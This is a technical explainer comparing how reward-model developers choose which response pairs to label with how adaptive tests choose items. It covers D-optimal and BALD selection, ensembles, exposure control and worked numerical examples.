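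The same curve appears when test developers calibrate new items, using people of known ability to estimate each item's a and b. People with ability near b are best for estimating b, but their answers provide little information about a, because someone exactly at b succeeds half the time whatever the value of a. If b is known, the information about a is (θ − b)²P(1 − P), which is the formula for a comparison with a in place of β and θ − b in place of ΔΦ. A reward model's weight is a slope, as a is.

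When an item's discrimination a and difficulty b are both unknown, the best design is a compromise. The design in *Application of Optimal Designs to Item Calibration* (Lu, 2014) gives the item to equal numbers of people with abilities 1.5434/a above and 1.5434/a below its difficulty. The first group answers correctly 82% of the time and the second 18%. Comparisons have no intercept to estimate, so the best gap for them is wider.

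The length-only pair shows why direction matters. It gives more information than any of the others, but only about the length weight. It suits a developer who wants to check whether annotators really don't care about length, but not one who is unsure about accuracy. Entropy sampling would rank this pair first because its p is 0.5, but it would rank a pair with ΔΦ = (0, 0.02) just as high, even though that pair gives 1/10,000 as much information.

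Near-ties are still worth labeling when the responses are very different, which may be why marketing researchers have had more success with them. *The Importance of Utility Balance in Efficient Choice Designs* (Huber and Zwerina, 1996) shows that surveys about products become more efficient when the options have similar chances of being chosen. A survey designer can give a much better product a much higher price, which makes the choice close even though the options are very different. A developer who samples two responses from the same language model has less control, and many of the close pairs will be nearly identical.

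### D-optimal selection

Researchers most often use the determinant to summarize the information from a whole batch in one number. If each comparison informs only one weight, as in the table, the determinant is the product of the total information about each weight. In general, it measures how precisely the data determine all the weights together, and it is zero if the data give no information about some combination of weights.

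The simplest version leaves out p and uses only the feature differences:

det(Σ ΔΦΔΦᵀ)

where Σ means adding up over the comparisons in the batch. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, use a criterion of this kind, generalized to questions with more than two answers. The developer can calculate it before collecting any labels. D-optimal selection uses the full Fisher information instead, with p taken from the current reward model:

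det(Σ p(1 − p)ΔΦΔΦᵀ)

If the developer can afford two of the four comparisons in the example, the criteria give these values:

| Selected comparisons | Feature differences only | D-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Small accuracy gap and length only | 0.16 | 0.0099 |
| Medium accuracy gap and length only | 16 | 0.42 |
| Large accuracy gap and length only | 144 | 0.089 |
| Medium and large accuracy gaps | 0 | 0 |

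Neither criterion selects two accuracy comparisons, because they would provide no information about length. But the version without p selects the large gap, whose outcome is nearly certain. The large gap would be the right choice if annotators reported the size of the difference with a constant amount of noise, as in linear regression. *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (2015) shows the same contrast for a single variable. The best design for linear regression uses the two most extreme values available, while the best design for logistic regression uses less extreme values if the range is wide enough.

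A high determinant also helps with predictions. Mukherjee and colleagues build on a theorem that Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz published in 1960. It shows that, in linear regression, the allocation of labels that maximizes the determinant also minimizes the largest prediction uncertainty among the candidates. A developer who cares only about predicting preferences therefore has a reason to maximize the determinant, although the theorem doesn't guarantee the lowest average uncertainty.

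Maximizing the determinant can distribute labels very differently from random selection, as a variation on an example by Mukherjee and colleagues shows. Suppose 999 of 1,000 comparisons have the same feature difference, and the last one differs in another feature. With 2,000 labels and repeated labeling allowed, random selection would give the last comparison two labels on average, while maximizing the determinant would give it 1,000. Using 1,000 labels on it is sensible if the unusual feature matters as much as the other one, but wasteful if that feature rarely comes up in use.

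So far, the developer has treated each batch as if it were the first. The past-aware version of D-optimal selection adds the information from earlier labels, I_past:

det(I_past + Σ p(1 − p)ΔΦΔΦᵀ)

Tests that measure several traits use the same rule. *A LASSO-Based Method for Detecting Item-Trait Patterns of Replenished Items*, a study of how to calibrate new items for such tests, selects the item that most increases the determinant of the information matrix for all the items so far. *D-optimal adaptive comparative judgment*, published by the English exam board AQA, applies D-optimal selection to comparisons of student work.

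When the developer adds comparisons one at a time, the rule has a simple interpretation. Each new comparison multiplies the determinant by

1 + p(1 − p)s²

where s is the standard error of the predicted difference in score, given the information so far. The best comparison combines an uncertain outcome with an uncertain prediction of the gap. Suppose earlier labels have provided information of 1 about the accuracy weight and 20 about the length weight. For the medium accuracy gap, s² is 4 and the determinant rises by 42%. For the length-only pair, s² is 0.2 and it rises by 5%. The length-only pair is the more informative of the two when nothing is known, but here the developer already knows a lot about length.

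The same formula discourages selecting near-copies, because once the developer selects a comparison, s falls for every comparison that resembles it, even before the label arrives. If the pool contained many copies of the medium accuracy gap, the developer would select 18 of them before the length-only pair became the better choice.

With a real reward model, the developer also needs a prior. A batch of 200 comparisons gives information about at most 200 independent combinations of weights. If there are 4,096 weights, the determinant of the information matrix is zero for every batch, and adding the past data doesn't help until there are at least 4,096 labels. The invented project will never have that many. Shen and colleagues describe a Bayesian version that adds a constant to the information about every weight, which is equivalent to assuming that the weights are not very large. Adaptive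 tests of several traits also use a prior. For example, *LASSO-Based Pattern Recognition for Replenished Items With Graded Responses* includes the known spread of the traits in the population.

Finding the best batch exactly is infeasible because there are too many ways to choose 200 comparisons from 20,000. Shen and colleagues approximate it by starting from the whole pool, calculating how much the determinant would change if each comparison counted slightly less, and keeping the comparisons with the largest effect. This is fast and favors unusual comparisons, but it doesn't account for whether the selected comparisons resemble each other. If the pool contains two copies of a very unusual pair, both may end up in the batch. Selecting comparisons one at a time avoids this but takes more computation.

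### What the information formula assumes

The formula treats the score as a weighted sum of fixed features. In a deep reward model, this describes only the final layer, so the formula counts the information a label provides about that layer's weights but not about the rest of the network. Liu and colleagues note that researchers have not fully studied how well such approximations work for deep reward models.

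The formula also relies on the predicted p. In the example, the estimated length weight is 0, so the predicted p is 0.5 for any two equally accurate responses, however much they differ in length. The information then appears to be 25 for a pair with ΔΦ = (0, 10) and 1 for a pair with ΔΦ = (0, 2). If the true length weight is 0.5, the actual values are 0.66 and 0.79, so the pair with the larger length difference is the worse choice. *Optimal Designs for the Bradley-Terry Paired Comparison Model* shows that the problem is general, since the structure of the best design changes substantially with the weights it is supposed to estimate. The problem is worst in the first batches, when the estimates are poor.

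Finally, the formula assumes that annotators often make errors when responses are close and almost never when they are far apart. If annotators instead click at random on 10% of comparisons, the best gap falls only slightly, from 2.4 to about 2.0, but the information from the large accuracy gap drops from 0.089 to 0.0036, less than the small gap provides. When an annotator picks the worse response when the gap is that large, it's nearly always a random click, but in a model that doesn't allow for random clicks, it would count as strong evidence about the weights.

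Other kinds of noise have the opposite effect. Liu and colleagues describe a model that multiplies the difference in score by each annotator's reliability. An annotator with half the normal reliability is most informative at a difference of 4.8, twice the usual one, because they can reliably detect only large differences. A developer therefore needs to know whether unreliable annotators judge poorly or aren't reading before deciding whether to give them easier or harder comparisons.

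### Comparisons whose winner is still in doubt

D-optimal selection favors comparisons that make the weight estimates precise, but a developer may only need to know which response is better, and these two goals can conflict. In the example, the comparison with the medium accuracy gap helps estimate the size of the accuracy weight. But if the developer is already sure that this weight is positive, a more precise value won't change the predicted winner of any pair that differs only in accuracy.

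Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, propose a criterion for predicting the more likely winner of every comparison in the pool. For each comparison, they consider a confidence interval for the difference in score. If the interval includes zero, the winner is still in doubt; otherwise the winner is settled, even if the interval is wide.

The ideal allocation of labels in their theory minimizes the largest value, over all comparisons in the pool, of

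s / |β·ΔΦ|

where s is again the standard error of the predicted difference and β·ΔΦ is the true difference. Minimizing the largest s alone is an established method called G-optimal selection. The denominator makes the criterion instance-dependent, which means that the allocation adapts to how close the comparisons in this particular pool are. A comparison with a true difference of 2 can tolerate a standard error 20 times as large as one with a difference of 0.1.

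The true differences are unknown in practice, so Zhao and Jun also offer a simple greedy rule. The developer selects the comparison with the largest value of

margin of error − |predicted difference|

This is how far the interval would have to shrink before it excluded zero. Here is how it ranks three invented comparisons:

| Comparison | Predicted difference | Interval | Margin of error minus difference |
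|---|---|---|---|
| Clear winner, imprecise estimate | 2.0 ± 1.8 | 0.2 to 3.8 | −0.2 |
| Winner in doubt | 0.3 ± 1.0 | −0.7 to 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Near-tie, precise estimate | 0.1 ± 0.15 | −0.05 to 0.25 | 0.05 |

The greedy rule selects the comparison with a difference of 0.3. Entropy sampling would select the near-tie, although there is little left to learn about it. D-optimal selection, adding one comparison at a time, would select the one with the clear winner. Its factor p(1 − p) lowers the value of lopsided comparisons, but not enough to offset the wide interval, and its score doesn't depend on whether the interval includes zero.

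Zhao and Jun prove that the greedy rule can need far fewer labels than a method that uses only the width of the intervals. In their example, each of d comparisons informs a different weight. The true difference is 1 for all but one of them, where it is a small number ε. Settling that close comparison takes on the order of 1/ε² labels. The width-only method spreads its labels almost evenly, so it needs about d/ε². The greedy rule stops labeling the easy comparisons once they are settled, so it needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 comparisons and ε = 0.1, the totals are 10,000 and 200 labels, ignoring constants and logarithms. The advantage would be smaller if comparisons shared features, since a label for one would also help to settle others.

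They also give a more elaborate algorithm, with a guarantee that the main term in its label requirement is within a constant factor of a lower bound for any method. The factor depends on the largest true difference in the pool. It is about 1.2 if no difference exceeds 2, but about 50 if differences reach 6. The remaining terms are a bigger obstacle, because with ten features, 20,000 candidates and 95% confidence, the formula gives more than three million labels for the warm-up phase alone. After the main phase, the algorithm also collects a second label for every selected comparison, because the confidence intervals are not valid for data chosen adaptively. Zhao and Jun's simulations use a practical version with a much shorter warm-up. Only the greedy rule is realistic for the invented project, and it performed better than D-optimal selection in their tests on human preference data.

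When using the greedy rule to choose a batch of 200, the developer should recalculate the margins of error after each selection. Otherwise near-copies of one doubtful comparison could fill the batch. The recalculation requires no labels.

A more basic objection is that the closest comparisons take the most labels to settle, yet errors on them do the least harm, because the two responses are almost equally good. When the rewards of two responses differ by 0.1, annotators prefer the better one only 52.5% of the time. Zhao and Jun argue that a reward model should capture fine distinctions and not just identify the best response, but they leave open how the reward model's accuracy affects the language model trained with it.

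Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, start from the language model instead. (This is a different Han from the author of the testing review.) They study direct preference optimization and prove that the shortfall in the final model's performance is roughly proportional to a sum of uncertainties, one for each direction in parameter space, weighted by how strongly that direction affects the model's choice of responses. Suppose there are two parameters, each comparison gives the same amount of information about one or the other, and an error in the first does nine times as much damage as an equal error in the second. D-optimal selection would divide the labels equally, while their criterion assigns three quarters of them to the first parameter, which reduces the expected damage by 20%. Calculating the criterion requires the final model's parameters, which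 aren't known when the comparisons are chosen, so they use the parameters from before preference training. They prove that this works well if training changes the parameters only a little.

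## Choosing comparisons while estimates are still poor

The computer calculates Fisher information at the current estimate, which can be far off after two or three test items or one small batch of comparisons. Most remedies average over all values that are still plausible given the answers so far.

### How tests cope with a poor estimate

Suppose a test's current estimate of θ is 0, with a confidence interval from −2 to 2, and two items are available:

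| Item | Information at 0 | Average information from −2 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 0 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| a = 2, b = 1.5 | 0.18 | 0.37 |

Maximum information selects the first item because it uses only the information at 0. The interval information criterion, one of several alternatives that Han describes, uses the average and selects the second. A related criterion averages over the whole scale and weights each θ by how well it explains the answers so far. Both criteria improved on maximum information for people with extreme ability in simulations by the researchers who proposed them.

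Another option is Kullback-Leibler information, which measures how well an answer would distinguish the current estimate θ₀ from some other value θ:

K(θ) = P(θ₀) log(P(θ₀) / P(θ)) + (1 − P(θ₀)) log((1 − P(θ₀)) / (1 − P(θ)))

The first item is better for telling 0 from 0.2 (0.0050 against 0.0041), but the second is much better for telling 0 from 2 (1.07 against 0.43). The computer averages K over a range around the estimate and narrows the range as answers accumulate. The second item has the higher average between −2 and 2, so the computer would give it early in the test and items like the first one later. Han reports that this method often reduced errors compared with maximum information in tests of fewer than 30 items.

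A third method, a-stratification, saves the most discriminating items for the end. In Han's example, a test gives nine items from a bank of 90. The developer sorts the bank by discrimination into three strata of 30. The first three items come from the least discriminating stratum, the next three from the middle one and the last three from the most discriminating. Within a stratum, the computer picks the item whose difficulty is closest to the current ability estimate.

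Suppose a test has to use one item with discrimination a = 2 and one with a = 0.8, each matched in difficulty to the current estimate. The estimate is off by 1.5 when the first item is chosen and exactly right when the second is chosen. Using the more discriminating item first gives 0.18 + 0.16 = 0.34 units of information, while using it second gives 0.11 + 1.00 = 1.11. Waiting helps because a discriminating item is informative only in a narrow range, so it loses more information when the estimate is wrong.

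Discriminating items also tend to be harder, which can leave a stratum short of easy items. Developers can avoid this by grouping items of similar difficulty and then dividing each group among the strata. The method also needs a large bank and a fixed test length, since the length determines when the last third of the test begins.

Averaging information over an interval still favors using discriminating items early. In the two-parameter model, the total area under an item's information curve equals a, so over a wide enough range the more discriminating item always has the higher average. Saving discriminating items for later helps only if the bank has few of them. Han simulated 2,000 people who each took 20 items from a bank of 400, and maximum information gave the smallest standard errors when there was no limit on how often items could be reused. With a bank of that size, the computer can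 use a discriminating item early and still find another one later. The main advantage of a-stratification in this simulation was that it used the bank more evenly.

### The first batch

Before there are any labels, a reward model with all its weights at zero predicts 50% for every comparison. Entropy sampling then can't rank the candidates, and D-optimal selection favors the comparisons with the largest feature differences, many of which will turn out to be lopsided. The simplest solution is to choose the first batch at random.

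Adaptive comparative judgement also usually starts with random pairs, but in this case early errors can persist. De Vrindt, Van den Noortgate and Debeer (2022), in *Text Mining to Alleviate the Cold-Start Problem of Adaptive Comparative Judgments*, describe how a weak essay paired with other weak essays can win several times and get a high estimate. The algorithm then pairs it with strong essays, and correcting the estimate may take many uninformative comparisons. To avoid this, they pair essays with similar text at first and give Fisher information more weight as judgments accumulate. In simulations, this reduced the number of judgments needed for accurate estimates.

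A few lucky wins distort a reward model less than they distort separate essay scores, because every label informs weights that all responses share. Comparing similar essays is useful when each essay has its own score, but this approach should not be used for a reward model, because two similar responses have a small ΔΦ and comparing them provides little information about the weights.

### Ensembles and two kinds of uncertainty

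After the first batch, the developer needs to know which weights are still plausible. A common method is to train an ensemble, a set of reward models that share the same labels but differ in their random starting weights or in how the data is resampled. The models should agree wherever the labels are sufficient to determine the answer.

Training many full models takes a lot of computation, so *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a method for generating preference data, trains several small networks on top of one frozen language model and uses the spread of their scores to measure uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares ways to measure this uncertainty, points out that the networks' scores can drift apart even when they agree on every comparison, because adding a constant to all of a network's scores doesn't change its predictions. Its ensembles therefore include a penalty that keeps scores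 centered on zero, and another that keeps each network near its own random start so that they don't all become the same.

An ensemble helps to separate two reasons why the outcome of a comparison may be uncertain. The model may have too little data, in which case more labels would help (epistemic uncertainty), or annotators may really disagree, so that the outcome stays uncertain however many labels the developer buys (aleatoric uncertainty). In each of the two invented ensembles below, four models predict the chance that an annotator prefers the first response in a comparison. Entropy is in bits, so a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1.

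| Ensemble | Predictions | Average prediction | Entropy of the average | Average of the four entropies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45, 0.49, 0.51, 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.996 | 0.004 |
| B | 0.10, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

The models in ensemble A all predict that annotators will be split, so one more label would hardly change anything. In ensemble B, every model is confident but one contradicts the rest, so a label would be strong evidence about which of them is right. Entropy sampling uses only the average prediction, so it selects A's comparison. Counting how many models favor each response also selects A's comparison, because A's models split two against two and B's split three against one.

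The last column gives the right ranking. It is the mutual information between the answer and the model's parameters:

mutual information = H(average p) − average of H(p)

*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) proposed selecting by this quantity and named the method Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD. The quantity equals the expected reduction in uncertainty about the parameters. Calculating that reduction directly would require updating the model for each possible answer to each candidate, or 40,000 updates for the 20,000 candidates in the invented project. The formula above needs only the current ensemble's predictions. Houlsby and colleagues also showed that the method works for pairwise preferences, since predicting a preference is a yes-or-no classification of the pair.

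BALD is closely related to D-optimal selection. Shen and colleagues note that if the plausible weights follow a normal distribution, minimizing their entropy amounts to maximizing the determinant of the information matrix, including past data. The two methods differ most when little is known about the weights. In the earlier example of two equally accurate responses and an estimated length weight of 0, a length difference of 10 appeared 25 times as informative as a difference of 2. If the plausible length weights are spread around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the mutual information is about 0.8 bits for the larger difference and 0.3 bits for the smaller. The larger difference is still more informative because it almost certainly reveals whether annotators like length, but no single answer can provide more than one bit.

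The separation is only as good as the ensemble. Suppose again that two medical responses differ only in a dangerous dose and that the language model represents them almost identically. If all the networks share that frozen language model, they will all predict about a 50% chance that an annotator prefers the first response. BALD would then treat the comparison as if annotators disagreed about it, although annotators with medical training might be unanimous. The developer can check a few such cases by buying repeated labels. If ten annotators all choose the same response, the 50% prediction is almost certainly wrong and the representation is missing a difference that matters to them.

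*RewardUQ* found that no method for estimating uncertainty was always best, and that the starting model mattered more than the method. Methods that keep the language model frozen did much better when it had already been trained on millions of other preferences. That earlier training gives a developer some of what a calibrated item bank gives a test. But *RewardUQ* trained its models on at least 62,000 comparisons, so its results may not hold after a first batch of 200.

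### Tracking plausible models in a subspace

An ensemble of five networks only roughly approximates the full range of plausible ones. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) instead keeps a probability distribution over the weights of a neural reward model and updates it after every label, much as an adaptive test updates θ. Doing this for all the weights would take too much computation. The network has two hidden layers of 64 units, with 4,096 weights between them, and the covariance matrix for those weights alone would have nearly 17 million entries.

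They therefore restrict the uncertainty to a subspace, a small set of directions in which the weights can move together. They first train the network on eight labels for 420 steps, save the weights at 200 of those steps, and find the 200 main directions in which the weights moved. A position in the subspace, z, then determines all the weights:

θ = Az + θ*

Here θ is the network's weights, θ* is the weights at the end of the warm-up, and A is the table that converts the 200 directions into changes to the weights. The table of uncertainties now has only 40,000 entries.

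After each label, an extended Kalman filter compares the predicted probability with the actual choice. It moves the estimate of z to reduce the error, with larger moves where the uncertainty is larger, and then lowers the uncertainty in the directions the label gave information about. The filter approximates the Bradley-Terry curve by a straight line near the current estimate and doesn't need to revisit old labels. To select the next comparison, Zhou and Biyik draw 100 sets of weights from the distribution and calculate the mutual information as for an ensemble.

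In 12 simulated control tasks, where each comparison shows two short sequences of movement, the method was about five times as fast as an ensemble of five networks, which had to retrain on all the labels after each new one. When Zhou and Biyik used mutual information to choose comparisons for their method, adaptive selection improved on random selection, but not by a statistically significant amount. When they used entropy or disagreement about the winner instead, adaptive selection did not improve on random selection.

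The method is fast, but it can't learn anything outside the chosen subspace, which in the standard version depends on eight labels. It is also sensitive to three settings for how much noise to expect, and a poor combination can make the model overfit after a few labels or barely learn. The distribution has a single peak, so it suits one annotator better than a group with conflicting tastes. Neither this method nor the alternatives did well on labels from a crowd of real annotators. Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the approach would work for reward models as large as language models. For the invented project, an ensemble of small networks on a frozen language model is the safer choice.

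### One step at a time or planning ahead

All the criteria so far select the item or comparison that looks best now, regardless of what it makes possible later. *Deep Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Li, Gibbons and Ročková, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a selection policy that plans ahead. The policy is a neural network that takes the current distribution over a person's traits and chooses the next item. It gets a penalty of 1 for every item that leaves the standard error of the target traits above 0.4, so it learns to finish tests in few items. Training uses only the known properties of the items and many thousands of simulated tests, with no real test takers.

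In a simulation with 200 items and five traits, three of which had to be measured precisely, the learned policy needed 22.4 items on average, compared with 25.8 for selection by mutual information, the best one-step rule. Li and colleagues then used 730 people's recorded answers to a 57-item test of cognitive function. The policy needed 11.1 items, compared with 14.2 for the best one-step rule. Training the policy for this test took about a day on a single graphics processor.

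Some of this gain may come from the learned policy's focus on the target traits rather than from planning, since the one-step rules were designed to measure all the traits. Houlsby and colleagues had already shown how to calculate mutual information for only the parameters of interest, but none of the one-step rules in the comparison did so.

Li and colleagues also prove that under certain conditions a one-step rule achieves at least half of the best possible result. These conditions are more likely to hold when the goal is to reduce uncertainty as much as possible with a fixed number of items than when it is to reach a target with as few items as possible. A developer limited to 2,000 labels is in the first situation, although a guarantee of half the best possible result is weak.

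The bigger obstacle is that the invented project has only one "examinee", the hypothetical average annotator, whereas a testing organization can train a policy once and use it for thousands of people. The project also has no calibrated items, so a simulated test would have to rely on guesses about the very weights that the developer is collecting labels to estimate. With only nine adaptive decisions to make, the developer gains more from choosing the 200 comparisons in each batch to complement each other than from training a policy.

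BALD scores each comparison separately, so the 200 comparisons with the highest scores may all resolve the same disagreement between models. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) adds a term that rewards variety among the selected prompts. This prevented redundant choices, but the method might also favor nonsensical prompts if they are scattered widely enough in the model's representation.

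### Batch size and retraining

Smaller batches let the developer use each label sooner. Shen and colleagues tried batches of 125, 250, 500 and 1,000 comparisons and retrained the reward model after each one. D-optimal selection worked better with smaller batches, while the other methods showed no clear trend. Retraining took a few minutes with 10,000 labels because their reward model was a small network on top of fixed representations.

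The number of batches is usually limited by how quickly annotators return labels. If a vendor delivers once a week, ten batches take ten weeks. A developer who has time for only five batches doesn't have to make them equal. Standard errors shrink roughly with the square root of the number of labels, so going from 200 to 400 labels reduces them by 29%, while going from 1,800 to 2,000 reduces them by only 5%. Batches of 125, 125, 250, 500 and 1,000 would put most of the updates early, when the estimates change fastest. The large final batch would need particular care to avoid near-copies.

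The developer can also update different parts of the model at different times. Retraining only the final layer or the small networks leaves ΔΦ unchanged, so the developer can do it after every batch. The developer still has to recalculate the information in the old labels each time, because p(1 − p) depends on the current weights. *RewardUQ* leaves out p(1 − p) to save time, but with only 2,000 labels the calculation is fast, and leaving it out would bring back the preference for lopsided comparisons.

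### Saving the most discriminating comparisons

For a reward model, a comparison with a large ΔΦ corresponds to a highly discriminating item and carries the same risk when estimates are poor. Suppose the estimated weights are 1.5 for accuracy and 0.5 for length. Comparisons with ΔΦ = (2, −6) and ΔΦ = (0.5, −1.5) both have a predicted outcome of 50-50, and the first appears 16 times as informative. If the true length weight is 1, the first provides 82% less information than predicted and the second 13% less, so the first is still about three times as informative. If the true length weight is 2, the first provides almost no information because annotators will nearly always make the same choice.

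This is a reason to avoid extreme differences in the first batch or two, but not to set up strata as test designers do. A test may have only 30 highly discriminating items, and each person can answer each item only once. The invented project has 20,000 candidates for 2,000 labels, and the developer can generate more, so using large differences early doesn't leave a shortage later.

Strata would also be unstable, because retraining the full reward model changes every ΔΦ. If the developer saves a comparison after the first batch because its responses look very different, that difference may look ordinary by the fifth. Rescoring the whole remaining pool after each round of retraining is better.

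## Preventing overuse of a few prompts and responses

When a computer ranks the same items by the same criterion for thousands of people, a small part of the item bank appears in most of the tests. Test developers watch for this by tracking each item's exposure rate, which is the share of tests in which it appears. The average rate is the test length divided by the size of the bank, so it is 5% for a 20-item test drawn from a bank of 400. Selecting comparisons adaptively can also concentrate labels on a few prompts or responses, although this does a different kind of harm.

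### Why the best items crowd out the rest

Selecting items by maximum information favors discriminating items so strongly that a good match in difficulty often can't make up for lower discrimination. Suppose one item has a = 2 and b = 0 and all the others have a = 1. For anyone with an estimated θ between −1.3 and 1.3, or about four people in five, that item is more informative than any of the others, even one that matches the person's level exactly. Starting every test at θ = 0 adds to the overuse, because everyone gets the same first item and then one of only two second items, depending on the first answer.

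Han simulated 2,000 people each taking 20 items from a bank of 400, using every combination of four selection criteria and five approaches to exposure control, one of which was no control. With maximum information and no control, more than half of the bank never appeared, while items with high discrimination appeared far too often. Difficulty matching and a-stratification both used the bank evenly without further control.

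Questionnaires have the same problem. In *Bayesian model-averaging stochastic item selection for adaptive testing*, Su, Choe and Chang (2025) simulated tests from several personality and attitude scales. On the longest scale, which has 120 items, maximum information used only 25 different items across 100 simulated 20-item tests for people at the same trait level. The problem is smaller when each test uses a large share of the bank. When Li and colleagues simulated 50-item tests from a bank of 150, none of the five methods they compared relied excessively on a few items.

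### Four ways to spread the use of items

The simplest control is the randomesque method, in which the computer picks at random from the best few items, say five. This does not cap the exposure rate, because an item can be among the best five many times during one test. If it stays there for ten selections, it has an 89% chance of appearing in the test. In Han's simulation, the method lowered the highest exposure rates only slightly, but it also did little harm to precision. *A Review of Item Exposure Control Strategies for Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Georgiadou, Triantafillou and Economides, 2007) describes studies in which the method worked well when choosing among six items but not among three.

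The progressive method uses more randomness early in the test, when the estimate of θ is poor anyway. *Methodological aspects of the highly adaptive testing design for PISA*, which proposes an adaptive design for an international study of school students, describes the steps. The computer calculates the information I of every unused item and notes the highest value, H. It then draws a random number R between 0 and H for each item and selects the item with the highest value of

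(1 − s)R + sI

where s is the share of the test that the person has completed. Suppose the best item has information of 0.6 and another has 0.2. At the start, each is equally likely to beat the other. After a quarter of the test, the weaker item wins 30% of the time, and halfway through it wins 6% of the time. Once the person has completed 60% of the test, it can no longer win.

The Sympson-Hetter method sets a cap and treats selecting an item and administering it as separate steps:

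P(administered) = P(selected) × P(administered once selected)

Suppose the computer selects an item in 50% of tests and the cap is 20%. The last probability must then be 0.2 / 0.5, or 0.4. Whenever the computer selects this item, it draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is 0.4 or less, the person gets the item. Otherwise, the computer sets the item aside and considers the next best one.

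However, holding back one item increases the use of another. In this example, the computer selects the item but holds it back in 30% of tests. If the same runner-up always replaces it, and the computer already selected that runner-up in 15% of tests, it now selects the runner-up in 45%. The runner-up then needs an administration probability of 0.44, which pushes more tests toward a third item. Developers therefore repeat the simulations until the probabilities settle, and Han warns that they have to start again if they change even one item in the bank. *Improving Item-Exposure Control in Adaptive Testing* (van der Linden and Choi, 2020) refines an alternative that adjusts such probabilities automatically during live testing.

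The fade-away method multiplies each item's information by C/U, where C is a usage limit and U is the actual number of times people have taken the item. With a limit of 500, an item with information of 0.6 and 400 past uses gets a value of 0.75, while an item with information of 0.4 and 100 past uses gets 2.0 and is selected first. The method requires a central server to keep the counts up to date. In Han's simulation, the method clearly lowered the highest exposure rates when items were selected by maximum information, but it did not necessarily bring neglected items into use.

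Developers can also combine methods. For the Duolingo English Test, Sharpnack, Tsigler and colleagues (2026), in *S2A3*, make the chance of selecting an item proportional to

w × I^β

where I is its expected information, w is a weight similar to a Sympson-Hetter probability, and β controls the randomness. If two items have the same weight and one is twice as informative, it is twice as likely to be selected at β = 1 and 16 times as likely at β = 4. In 100,000 simulated sessions with a target of 1%, the highest exposure rates came out between 1.09% and 1.24%, so the weights enforce the cap only approximately.

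### What exposure control costs

Limiting overuse often reduces precision only slightly on average. *Improving item pool utilization for health professions examinations* compares selection methods for an exam of variable length. The typical error was 0.204 with maximum information and 0.210 with a-stratification, although some of the loss in such an exam can appear as longer tests instead. Leroux, Lopez and colleagues (2013), in *A Comparison of Exposure Control Procedures in CATs Using the 3PL Model*, tested a combination of the progressive method and a cap. The combination used almost all of a large bank, while the other methods used about 52% or less, and precision was similar.

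The loss can be much larger for people with extreme ability. Some programs apply the cap within each ability group, because an item could appear in every test taken by the top 2% of candidates and still have an overall exposure rate of only 2%. When Han capped exposure at 20% within each of six ability groups, errors rose sharply for θ below −1.5 or above 1.5, because the bank had too few very easy and very hard items. This happened whichever selection criterion the test used.

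If each item can appear in at most 20% of a group's tests, a 20-item test needs at least 100 suitable items for that group. If the bank has only 40, they can fill an average of eight places per test, and poorly matched items must fill the other 12. Under the Rasch model, if those 12 items are two logits too easy or too hard, the total information falls from 5 to about 3.3, and the standard error rises from 0.45 to 0.55. Han suggests raising the cap, using fewer ability groups or adding items of extreme difficulty.

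### Leaked answers and wasted coverage

In *Maximum information stratification method for controlling item exposure in computerized adaptive testing*, Barrada, Mazuela and Olea give two reasons for controlling exposure: candidates may share the items that appear often, and money spent developing unused items is wasted.

The risk from examinees telling others about the items they saw depends on the overlap rate, which Barrada's *Comparison of methods for controlling maximum exposure rates in computerized adaptive testing* defines as the average proportion of items that two examinees have in common. If 20-item tests draw evenly on all 400 items in a bank, the overlap rate is 5%. If they draw evenly on only 100, it is 20%, and an examinee who talks to a few earlier ones can learn much of the test.

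This security concern hardly applies to preference data. A comparison has no correct answer to memorize, and an annotator gains nothing from hearing about it in advance, unless the developer uses it to check the annotator's work. Han says that exposure control is unnecessary for personality measures and medical questionnaires, which also have no correct answers. Even without a security risk, uneven exposure can cause problems with calibration and content coverage, so the PISA design uses the progressive method.

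The economic reason does apply to preference data, but the waste is in labeling. A testing organization pays to write and calibrate each item, so it loses money on items it never uses. A reward model's developer can generate another response for very little, so leaving 18,000 of 20,000 candidates unlabeled is no loss. The developer spends its money on annotators, and wastes it by buying labels that largely repeat each other while other kinds of request get none.

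### How a few prompts and responses take over

D-optimal selection tends to produce anchors, which are responses that appear in comparisons with many others. Shen and colleagues showed this in a small example where each "response" was a point on a plane. In each of four rounds, every selection method chose 200 comparisons among 1,000 points. D-optimal selection picked a varied set of points but often compared many of them with the same one, probably because the features of a response with an unusual representation differ greatly from those of almost every other response, so many of its comparisons look informative.

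In most preference data, annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, which limits how often any prompt or response can be used. Suppose the 20,000 candidate comparisons in the invented project come from 2,000 prompts with five responses each, which gives ten pairs per prompt. A response can then appear in at most four different comparisons, and a prompt in ten. Comparing responses to different prompts removes these limits. Shen and colleagues found that such comparisons made all of their methods more efficient, but a developer who allows them has more reason to count how often each response appears.

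D-optimal selection performed best, even with anchors, in Shen and colleagues' experiments with responses from language models. But the labels came from an existing reward model and so followed one consistent standard. Human annotators may react to a particular response in ways that the features don't represent, and if that response is an anchor, the reaction affects many labels.

The same prompts can also recur within a batch. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* presents a method, BAL-PM, that addresses this problem. Its experiments used a dataset of about 93,000 human comparisons between summaries of only about 14,000 distinct Reddit posts. In batches of 320 selected with BALD alone, only about 70% of the prompts were distinct, and the first batch included some prompts more than ten times. BALD did no better than random selection on this dataset.

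BAL-PM adds a second term to the BALD score:

mutual information + β × novelty of the prompt

To calculate novelty, the developer represents each prompt as a point, using the last layer of a language model. Prompts far from their neighbors start with higher novelty. Each time the method selects a comparison, it lowers the novelty of that prompt and of others close to it. The first selection nearby lowers a prompt's total score by β, the second by β/2, the third by β/3 and so on. The mutual information stays the same until the developer has new labels and retrains the ensemble, but updating novelty only requires counting, so the method can do it after every selection.

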